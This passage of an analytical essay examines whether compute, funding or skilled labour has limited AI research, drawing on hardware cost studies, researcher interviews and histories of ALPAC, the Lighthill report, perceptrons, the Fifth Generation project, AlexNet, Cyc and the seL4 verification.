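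Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long it would take to train several well-known models on such hardware. One was Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s with default settings, the same training would take 41 days, or 164 GPU-days. Better software settings cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Some of the gain came from code tuned to the chip, but more came from saving memory, which leaves room to process more data at once. One way to save memory is to divide parts of the model among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each. The team tested up to 22 combinations of these methods, because the best combination depends on the model and the machine.

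In this case, skilled labour replaced more than half of the compute. The team released its code, so others don't have to repeat the search.

The times are projections. The team timed a few training steps and multiplied by the number of steps in the full run, which leaves out crashes, queues and failed first attempts. Combined with the prices in the paper, they show what a researcher pays to get a result sooner:

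| Machine | Approximate price | Days to train Pythia-1B | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 108 | 216 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 | 72 |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 | 32 |

Moving from the cheapest machine to the pair of H100s costs $56,000 and saves 92 days, or about $600 per day. Doubling the number of H100s costs another $70,000 and saves only eight more days, at almost $9,000 per day. The A100s are a bad buy here because the H100 pair is cheaper and slightly faster.

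These prices make speed look more expensive than it is for a laboratory that keeps its machines busy. In a year of constant use, four H100s could train the model about 45 times, at roughly $2,900 of hardware per run. Two RTX 3090s could do it about three times, at roughly $1,200 per run, so the fast machine costs about two and a half times as much for each result. (This ignores electricity and assumes that both machines are worthless after a year.)

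A student with other work may hardly notice a 108-day wait. But if she needs five runs and each depends on the result of the one before, the cheap machine takes a year and a half, while the fast one takes 40 days. As models grow, waiting longer stops being a practical alternative to spending more. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 7,157 days, or nearly 20 years, on two RTX 3090s and 32 days on eight H100s.

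Limited funding can also hold back the rest of the field. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that links images and text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to one part of the training method, and it took about three years for more controlled experiments to show that they had overestimated that part's importance. If more groups could have afforded such experiments, someone might have found this out sooner. A survey about rejected projects won't detect this kind of delay if nobody proposed the experiment.

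Newer evidence on academic hardware is scarce. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still takes its figures of about four GPUs and no cloud budget from the 2024 survey. It contrasts them with Epoch AI's count of notable AI models in 2024, nearly 90 percent of which came from industry and none from academia.

### If researcher time were abundant

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in researcher time. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would grow only at the usual rate.

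Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit in this scenario. The interviewees expected AI progress to become perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, with a great deal of uncertainty:

| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years of progress in 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times |
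| 4 | 10 years in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

The top of the range comes from one person, although Researcher 4 also gave a figure of ten times for only the first three years' worth of progress. The five disagreed even more about how to get around the limit. Researcher 3 thought dividing resources better among teams could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, whereas Researcher 4 said this "doesn't matter very much". Several thought abundant labour would allow many more small experiments, since these mainly take time to code. But small experiments can mislead. One interviewee noted that training a model on human ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

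In the formula from the previous section, with a = 0.5, a 900-fold increase in researcher time multiplies output by 30 if s is 1 and by about 8 if s is 0.8. All five estimates are below 30, so they fit a value of s somewhat below 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. But compute may not be the only reason the estimates are low. One interviewee pointed out that adding engineers can slow a project down, because they make work for each other.

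The scenario also makes people more likely to name compute. It multiplies research labour by 900 and leaves compute on its old path, so almost any laboratory would run short of compute. The director of the laboratory in the opening section, which had too few researchers to keep its GPUs busy, would correctly tell CSET that she needs to hire and Forethought that experiments would hold her back in its scenario.

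A few remarks in the interviews concern the present. One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for compute. Another said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use, more than a shortage of compute does. Owen (2024) also interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and most of them expected that AI able to pass existing tests of engineering skill would speed up AI research significantly. This suggests that engineers' time limits the pace of research at least somewhat.

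The two studies had only 13 participants between them, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Forethought found its five participants through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

More recent statements from the leading companies are hard to interpret. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that several of them feared they had spent too little on compute. This was partly because demand for their products had surged, so the shortage might affect serving customers more than research, although both can use the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits research at the frontier.

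### How reliable the answers are

All of these studies rely on people describing their own work, often from memory. The median respondent to the Georgetown survey spent eight minutes on 30 to 35 questions, some of which were about the GPU-hours used for a project years earlier. Written records can also be unreliable. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, 46 percent of the authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated and 15 percent reported using fewer. Some said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper.

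Questions about what would happen under other conditions are even harder to answer. METR (2026) urges caution about its own survey on the use of AI at work, because people in an early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup in the newer survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. The engineers who talked to Forethought had less experience to draw on than the people METR surveyed, who had used AI, because none of the engineers had ever worked with 900 times as much labour.

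Researchers also have reasons to prefer some answers over others. In the Georgetown survey, 59 percent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40 percent expected the same of the next decade. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31 to 53 percent. Gilbert + Tobin quotes the full report's warning that this shift "could be a reflection of the researchers' own interests". Researchers tend to value progress that needs their ingenuity over progress that comes from buying more chips. The same preference could have raised the scores for talent elsewhere in the survey.

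The surveys that dealt mainly with compute probably have the opposite bias. A working group on efficient NLP ran the 2021 survey, and the 2024 survey of academic hardware spread partly through social media. In both cases, people frustrated with their GPUs had more reason than others to reply. The shares who could not run important experiments or were dissatisfied with their clusters are therefore probably higher than in the field as a whole.

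## Funding booms and cuts in the history of AI

Researchers can only guess what they would have done with more or less money, but they can study what happened when funding changed sharply. Governments have several times withdrawn most of the money from one approach to AI, and in the 1980s Japan and the United States each spent hundreds of millions of dollars on others. If money was the main constraint, progress should have slowed after the cuts and sped up after the booms. This is a rough test, because the funders did not choose the approaches at random.

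### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s, US agencies began paying for research on using computers to translate Russian scientific papers. In 1963 the main funders (the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation) asked for an outside assessment, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the agencies' support at $19.8 million over about a decade. Hutchins (*ALPAC*, 1996) thinks American translation research received closer to $12–13 million, since up to two-thirds of the Air Force's share may have gone to computer equipment.

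The committee compared machine translation with human translation. The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. Readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of human ones, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. There was no shortage of translators, as about 500 were looking for work in Washington. The committee concluded that useful machine translation was not in prospect and not urgently needed.

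The committee wanted some of the research to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on translation. But according to Hutchins, substantial US funding for machine translation ended for about twenty years.

Part of the decline came before the ALPAC report. The Air Force cut its annual spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then spent $2 million in 1964 and only $680,000 in 1965. Projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended by 1964, and Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The German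 company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978.

Hutchins notes that work also continued in Europe and Japan, which makes them a crude comparison group. The best-known success of the period was METEO, a Canadian system that began translating weather forecasts in 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same few sentence patterns. No country that kept funding the research got good automatic translation of general text in those years. The approach that eventually led to it began at IBM in the late 1980s, with programs that learned from millions of sentences of Canadian parliamentary debate in English and French. Researchers in 1966 had neither that much machine-readable text nor the computers to process it, so extra money for the existing projects would probably not have achieved the original goal, though it might have produced more systems like METEO.

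### The Lighthill report and British AI

Britain's most important AI laboratory was at the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie wanted to build intelligent robots. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill was an outsider to AI and spent about two months on the review. The council published it with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the brain, but he was much more critical of the work meant to connect them, which was mainly robot building.

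The council had probably made up its mind beforehand, at least in part. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave early direction to this apparently independent report. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* makes the stronger claim that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the laboratory's founders also disagreed so badly about the aims of AI that one left in 1970, and that news of the quarrels prompted the council's review. Howe later ran the department, so he knew the people involved but was not a neutral observer.

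British academics lost confidence in AI for about a decade, but research continued. Edinburgh started teaching undergraduates, worked on automated reasoning and produced an influential version of Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. When the government's Alvey programme brought new money in 1983, Howe's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Funding clearly limited how many people Edinburgh could employ, but it is harder to say whether it limited the quality of their ideas, since Edinburgh produced its version of Prolog before the new money arrived.

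People often call the years after the Lighthill report the first "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence collapsed. Communications of the ACM questions whether the collapse was general. Membership of the AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding or results, so it could have grown even while the few laboratories that had depended on large military contracts struggled.

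### Neural networks and *Perceptrons*

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. A simple rule adjusts the weights after each mistake.

Some tasks are impossible for such a machine. For example, it can't take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Let the weights be v and w and the threshold t. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. The output must be 1 when only one input is 1, so v and w must each exceed t, and their sum must therefore exceed t too. But the output must be 0 when both inputs are 1, so v + w must not exceed t. No choice of weights works. An extra layer of units between input and output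 solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable rule for adjusting the weights of several layers at once.

Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that most of the field's decline came before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved these limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The popular account is that the book scared off funders and ended the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford gave up on neural networks around 1965, after repeatedly failing to train several layers. It applied its learning rule to antennas instead, and the rule later became standard in modems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped at about the same time, when its money was running out and it couldn't solve the training problem either. It spent up to two years persuading ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,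 to pay for a robot called Shakey, which used hand-written symbolic programs.

Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, carried on but could not get a large grant. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that this was already true well before the book appeared. His office could offer $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Denicoff thought it "too easy an answer" to say that more money would have brought more progress, and his former colleague Marshall Yovits said that a large machine would have been pointless. Both men had worked for the office that turned down the larger projects, so they had some reason to take this view. A Cornell colleague remembered instead that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and lost nearly all of it to the Mansfield Amendment, which from 1970 restricted Pentagon funding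 to research with a direct military use.

Funding for neural networks also came after the field had revived. A few people worked on them through the 1970s, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method that works backwards from the output error to calculate how each weight in every layer should change. Olazaran cites an estimate that the research community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, began studying the field only in October 1987. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

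### Why a cut proves so little

Funders usually cut approaches that already look weak, so comparing these with the approaches that kept their funding can make cuts look more harmful than they were. Suppose a funder supports 100 approaches, half of them promising and half stuck, and classifies 80 percent of each half correctly. It cuts the 50 that look stuck, of which 40 really are. Suppose also that every promising approach advances and every stuck one stagnates, regardless of funding. Eighty percent of the approaches that lost funding will stagnate, compared with 20 percent of those that kept it, even though the cuts had no effect.

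Measuring the effect of a funding cut requires knowing what would have happened to the same approach without the cut. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can get closer by comparing projects that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly lost one, as some studies do. They can also look for cuts made for reasons unrelated to the approach's merits. The Mansfield Amendment is the closest example in this history, because Congress was worried about military influence over science rather than about perceptrons. However, most neural network researchers had already left the field by 1970.

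The historical record is also skewed toward approaches that were later revived. Historians write a great deal about the neglect of neural networks because neural networks came back. An approach that would have worked, but lost its funding in 1970 and was never revived, is missing from their histories.

The cases support two narrower conclusions. Work that continued after a cut did not need that particular funder. A fully funded programme that still missed its goals lacked something its money couldn't buy in time.

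### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent roughly 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million, on it over about ten years. The planners wanted computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and converse in ordinary language. They chose logic programming as the foundation, and Howe credits Edinburgh's Prolog with a strong influence on the project. They aimed to build a machine with many processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second.

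The engineers largely succeeded with the hardware, building machines with hundreds of processors and reaching the lower end of the speed target. They also wrote a parallel programming language and an operating system. But the machines did not converse or understand speech as the planners had hoped, and industry didn't adopt them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones for logic. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away.

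The American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA planned three demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The idea was that better chips would make better computers possible, and these would run the better AI software that the demonstrations needed.

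In 1985 DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle drove about a kilometre of road at 3 kilometres an hour. It later went faster, but it still made errors in shadows and changing light, and DARPA ended the project before the vehicle could do anything the Army needed. The Strategic Computing Initiative, which funded the vehicle, also helped pay for parallel computers, speech recognition and planning software, but it did not produce the general machine intelligence that was supposed to connect them.

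Strategic Computing is the weaker test of the two. DARPA cut the AI part of its budget from 1987, so a defender could say the money stopped too soon. The Japanese project ran its full course, so its failure suggests that its main problem was the choice of method, and that money made this choice harder to reverse because the project had built its machines, language and staff around logic programming. Neither case shows that money was useless, since both programmes trained many researchers and nobody knows how much less they would have achieved on a tenth of the budget.

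### The return of neural networks

Neural networks fell out of favour again in the 1990s, when other learning methods often worked as well on the small datasets of the time and were easier to analyse. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural networks led by Hinton, of the University of Toronto. It gave modest support to a scattered group of researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and paid for them to meet regularly.

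Eight years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now called AlexNet in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Entrants could make five guesses per picture. All of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, or about 11 GPU-days on roughly $1,000 of hardware. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the spectacular results that such networks later achieved in image recognition and translation.

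Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do about 2 billion a second at its peak and would have needed eight years, so no realistic grant could have produced AlexNet in the 1980s. By 2004, a hundred ordinary PCs, each doing a few billion operations a second, could in theory have done the job in about a month. Splitting the work among them would have been difficult, but the machines would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a normal sum for a research grant. Between 2004 and 2012, then, researchers lacked compute partly because they lacked money, or because nobody was willing to spend it on neural networks.

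Data mattered at least as much as the graphics cards. AlexNet was trained on pictures from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began to publish in 2009 after paying tens of thousands of people online to check the labels. A network with 60 million weights, like AlexNet, can memorise a small dataset. Even with 1.2 million pictures, the AlexNet team had to create altered copies and randomly switch off units during training to prevent this. Without ImageNet, the result would probably have been much less impressive, even with the same graphics cards.

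CIFAR's money bought little data or hardware, but it helped to keep people working on an unpopular approach until both became available. That may have been important, but researchers outside the programme also succeeded. In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained similar networks on graphics cards and won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. Without CIFAR, someone would probably have had a similar success within a few years, though perhaps with fewer trained people ready to build on it.

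The low price of AlexNet is also misleading. It excludes years of salaries, data labelling and failed experiments, as well as the billions that chip makers had spent developing graphics cards, largely with money from video game players.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Two well-known essays explain why some approaches win, and they have different implications for funders. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argues that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years general methods that can use much more of it overtake the hand-built program. The built-in knowledge often makes it harder for the program to use the extra computing. Sutton's examples include chess,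 where deep search beat programs based on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rules about words and sounds. He names search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computing.

Olazaran describes NETtalk, a neural network that learned in 1986 to turn text into speech. Its developers built it in a summer, but it performed worse than DECtalk, a rule-based commercial product that had taken years of expert work. A company choosing between the two in 1986 would have been right to buy DECtalk.

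The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that successful image networks contain a great deal of human design. For example, their structure lets them recognise the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Rosenblatt's simplest perceptrons lacked this property, and he admitted that they could not recognise a square on the right after learning one on the left. People also choose the network's structure and label its data. In Brooks's view, the human effort has moved rather than disappeared.

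Sutton's rule is also difficult to apply in advance. The Fifth Generation project bet on search, a general method that uses a great deal of compute, and it still failed. Its planners could have taken Sutton's essay as support for their choice. Sutton could argue that their mistake was relying on people to write down the knowledge that the machines would search, as the American project Cyc also did. But this explanation is of little help to funders, who have to choose a general method before they know whether it will succeed.

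In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications done at the same time, which graphics chips (GPUs) happened to do much better than ordinary processors. One of her examples is a 2012 Google experiment in which a network learned to recognise cats using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. She concludes that neural networks lost decades for lack of suitable hardware, and that other good ideas may be in the same position today.

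The history in Olazaran's interviews only partly fits Hooker's argument. Neural network researchers in the 1960s built their own hardware, but the lack of a training rule stopped them. Symbolic AI is harder for Hooker to explain. Companies built special computers for its programming languages, the Japanese government paid for more, and the approach still lost. She could reply that ordinary chips, with their much larger market, improved too fast for any special machine to keep up. Once neural networks worked, Google and others designed chips for them, so their hardware advantage is now partly a result of their success.

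If Sutton is right, a funder should prefer approaches that improve with more compute and be wary of paying experts to write knowledge into programs. Hooker's argument implies that this policy will keep favouring whatever runs well on GPUs. She estimates that developing a new kind of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. A researcher whose idea runs badly on GPUs would need that money before finding out whether the idea works, and a grant for salaries and ordinary computing would fall far short.

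## Approaches that depend on years of skilled labour

Some approaches to AI run on ordinary computers, but their researchers say they lack the years of skilled work required and the money to pay for it. The best-known example is Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that people wrote by hand. Researchers have described similar shortages in formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, and in whole brain emulation, the attempt to copy a brain's workings in software. Researchers in all three areas have since put in a lot of labour or found ways to automate it, with very different results.

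### Cyc

Douglas Lenat left Stanford in 1984 to start Cyc at MCC, a consortium of American companies formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described two major limits on large programs. They broke down on problems their builders had not foreseen, and they took too much manpower to build. Lenat's solution was to do the labour once, by encoding general knowledge that any later program could use.

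Staff wrote this knowledge as assertions in a logical language, and programs called inference engines drew conclusions from them. An early version of Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Staff had entered the fact that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue must keep its shape. Encyclopedias leave out facts like this because every reader knows them, so staff had to notice each one and write it down.

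Lenat expected adding entries to Cyc to get easier, because engineers could copy and edit similar entries and would have better ones to copy as the collection grew. He also expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by reading. The original plan was to encode about 30,000 encyclopedia articles in roughly 150 person-years.

Ten years later, in another article called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 2,000 person-years and $200 million for 30 million assertions.

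MCC's member companies paid for the project at first. In 1995 it became a company, Cycorp, which relied on contracts for income. By 2002 the project had cost about $60 million, $25 million of it from the military. Clients included DARPA, the National Security Agency and the CIA. Between 2004 and 2008, Cycorp built a database of terrorist groups and attacks for the US government. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reported that the company's 54 employees sold services mainly to pay for the knowledge base. Lenat estimated at the time that perhaps half of the funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go, so the 2,000 person-years probably overstate the work on common sense.

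Staff spent most of that first person-century writing down knowledge, so compute was not the main limit on building Cyc. Compute mattered more for using Cyc, because the logical language was so expressive that a general inference engine could search almost endlessly for a chain of reasoning. Staff therefore wrote more than 1,100 specialised engines, each fast on a narrow kind of problem. The most general engine was so slow that the whole system ran faster without it, and Cycorp switched it off in 2010. Writing the specialised engines used labour in place of compute, though faster computers alone would not have solved a problem that grows so quickly with the number of assertions.

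Cyc never learned to read on its own. In 1990 Lenat expected it to do so by 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within another ten years. By 2016, when MIT Technology Review published *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, he considered Cyc's general knowledge essentially complete and was selling it. In 2023 staff were still checking each axiom by hand before entering it. That year Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that ChatGPT, which relied on compute and huge amounts of text, was often better than Cyc at understanding language.

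Still, Cyc may have achieved some of what Lenat wanted. Staff added 120,000 assertions for a system that answered questions about heart surgery at the Cleveland Clinic, but Lenat said that 95 percent of the assertions the system used to answer queries were already in Cyc. The cost of each entry also fell, from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015, by Liu's estimate. Existing knowledge may have made new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had predicted, but Liu suggests that the later entries may have been easier in themselves, because many were business rules that clients had already written down.

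The nearest thing to an open contest was the pilot of Project Halo, which began in 2002 with money from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and build a system that could answer new exam questions. All three systems performed about as well as the median human. Cycorp's 18 years of earlier work gave it no obvious advantage, even over the German company Ontoprise, which started without a knowledge base. However, the contest hardly tested common sense, because the organisers had deliberately chosen a subject that needed little outside knowledge. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost of hand-encoding at $10,000 per page.

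### Too little effort or the wrong approach

Cyc might have fallen short because it still lacked too much knowledge, or because nobody can capture common sense well in hand-written logic. A funder who believed the first explanation would pay for more staff, while one who believed the second would stop. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, described how outside experts could investigate. They would give Cyc common-sense problems and, whenever it failed, look inside to find out why:

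- If the necessary knowledge is missing, they would measure how long it takes to add without spoiling other answers. A shortage of labour would show up here.
- If the knowledge is there but the inference engines are too weak to use it, the method is at fault.
- If the engines could find the answer but would take too long, the limit is compute, or an inefficient method.
- If Cyc finds the right answer but prefers a wrong one, the method is again at fault, and adding more entries could make things worse.

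In the statue example, someone who saw only the wrong answer could not tell whether the store lacked the fact about shape or the engine had failed to apply it. Checking a random sample of entries would not help much. As Davis points out, nearly everything in a hand-built store is presumably true, so the question is how much it lacks, and nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare it with.

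Outsiders never had the access this investigation required. According to a Usenet exchange between Goetz and Sandvik (1994), Cyc was free then, but only to people who signed an NDA. Cycorp later released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc. Its last version, from 2012, had about 2 million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. Researchers could license a version with 5 million. If either version failed a test, the missing knowledge might have been in the full Cyc, which Cycorp never released. The company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, and the research version disappeared around 2019.

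Cyc's method was almost as hard to examine as its content. Liu found only two brief public explanations of how Cyc coordinated its inference engines. Several organisations evaluated Cyc privately but did not publish the results. Former employees have written anonymously that programmers sometimes hand-coded the answers a client needed, while Lenat believed Cyc had derived them from general principles. Nobody has verified these accounts. If they are accurate, a client's satisfaction would be poor evidence that the common-sense knowledge worked.

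Critics had limited evidence to work from. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, tried Cyc on a visit in 1994. According to a second-hand account in a later forum post, *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Cyc covered less than a third of what Pratt expected from Lenat's reports. That result fits either explanation. Copeland's *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997) instead examined the published design and found disappointingly weak solutions to several basic problems, such as how to represent causes and reason from contradictory beliefs. This supports the view that the approach was wrong, but Cycorp could have found better solutions afterwards without publishing them.

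Cycorp had understandable reasons for secrecy. It had few assets besides the knowledge base, some of its contract work was confidential, and selling services funded the project for decades without outside investors. The company said it withdrew OpenCyc because people were mistaking the fragment for the whole system. The complaint was fair, but releasing the whole system would also have solved the problem. In a largely admiring obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus (2023) calls the proprietary content Cyc's biggest problem from an academic perspective. He also quotes a researcher who had used Cyc's representations for decades and still considered them the most expressive available.

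Outsiders without access to Cyc can still compare it with Lenat's predictions. Around 1991 he expected that with about 10 million facts, Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff. It now has three times as many, after about 13 times the labour originally planned, so the planned effort was not enough. Cycorp rewrote the knowledge base in a new language in the 1990s, so a fact in 1991 may not be equivalent to an assertion today, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A defender could still say that the real threshold is 100 million. Only access to the system could show whether failures were becoming rarer as the knowledge base grew.

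The examination Davis proposed would have needed four or five core experts, each working for several months over about two years, perhaps as many part-time consultants, and about two months of a Cycorp employee's time. Even with the extra documentation he wanted from Cycorp, this would have amounted to well under 1 percent of the labour that went into Cyc.

### Formal verification and seL4

Formal verification checks a program's behaviour in every case, provided the proof's assumptions hold, while testing checks only the cases someone tries. The classic example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may run and communicate). Gerwin Klein led the Australian team that finished the main proof in 2009.

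The team first wrote an abstract specification in logic, describing what each kernel operation should do but not how. For example, the specification might require only that the scheduler pick some task that is ready to run. A second, more detailed specification described the data structures and the steps. The C program came last, and the team translated it into logic using a mathematical model of what C instructions mean.

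They then proved that the C program could do only what the detailed specification allowed, and that the detailed specification allowed only what the abstract one did. C code that always picks the most urgent ready task satisfies the example above, but if the code can ever pick a task that is not ready, the proof fails and the team has found a bug.

Much of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must always be true, for example that two objects never occupy the same memory. The team had to show that each one held when the kernel started and that no operation could break it. A program called Isabelle checked every step of the proof, so a reader does not have to trust the team.

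Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 165,000 without the proofs that software generated. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. Design, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including about 20 for the proof. At 220 working days a year, the proof took more than half a day for each verified line of C.

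About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take only about 6. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified program for translating C into machine instructions, took about 3 person-years. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, 2016) lists cost as a reason that verification was still far from mainstream, with projects taking several person-years or even person-decades.

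A single computer can check the finished seL4 proof, so compute did not limit the checking. Finding a proof is much harder. In a 2014 interview, Klein told Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, that automated reasoning needs a lot of computing power even for simple problems. For seL4, people supplied the ideas that a computer would otherwise have had to search for.

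Unlike Cyc, seL4 achieved its team's goal, and later work took less labour. The team could prove security properties of the short abstract specification without returning to the C code. Proving integrity, meaning that programs cannot change data without permission, took one-twentieth of the labour of the original verification.

Klein also told Muehlhauser that good design can remove much of the labour. For example, if only one component should be able to write to a log file, engineers can put a small filter in front of the file system to block attempts by the others. They then need to verify only the filter, rather than prove that every other component leaves the file alone. Code not designed for verification takes much more work to verify, and by the time a proof reveals a serious flaw, it may be too late to change the design.

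The original proof did not cover the start-up code or the 600 lines of assembly code, and Heiser (2026) notes that a correct C program still depends on the compiler that translates it. Each type of processor also needs further work. The seL4 Foundation announced only recently that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm chips were complete.

AI can now write a good part of such proofs. A fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, compared with 27.06 percent for earlier attempts. The model did slightly better on 451 theorems from three other security projects. Today's leading models are far more capable, so these figures probably understate what AI can do.

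The labour this saves is harder to estimate. Suppose people had spent only a fifth of their proof-writing time on the half of the theorems that the model proved, because those were easier. The model would then save a fifth of that time, and none of the time spent deciding what to prove. The test also gave the model theorems that people had already stated correctly. The seL4 proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Verifying a new kernel with AI and counting the hours people spend would be a better measure.

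Specifications could become the larger part of the work. He (2026) says that writing them, like writing proofs, demands immense human effort. Isabelle rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, but it cannot detect when a specification allows something its writers meant to forbid. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will make both specifications and proofs cheaper, but says that the size of large projects and organisational inertia may remain obstacles for some time. It suggests that cautious funders start with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, a limit more than 20 times the size of seL4.

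### Whole brain emulation

An emulation of a mouse brain would begin with a connectome, a map of all its neurons and the connections between them. Researchers cut the brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes splits one neuron into two or joins two into one. People called proofreaders correct these errors.

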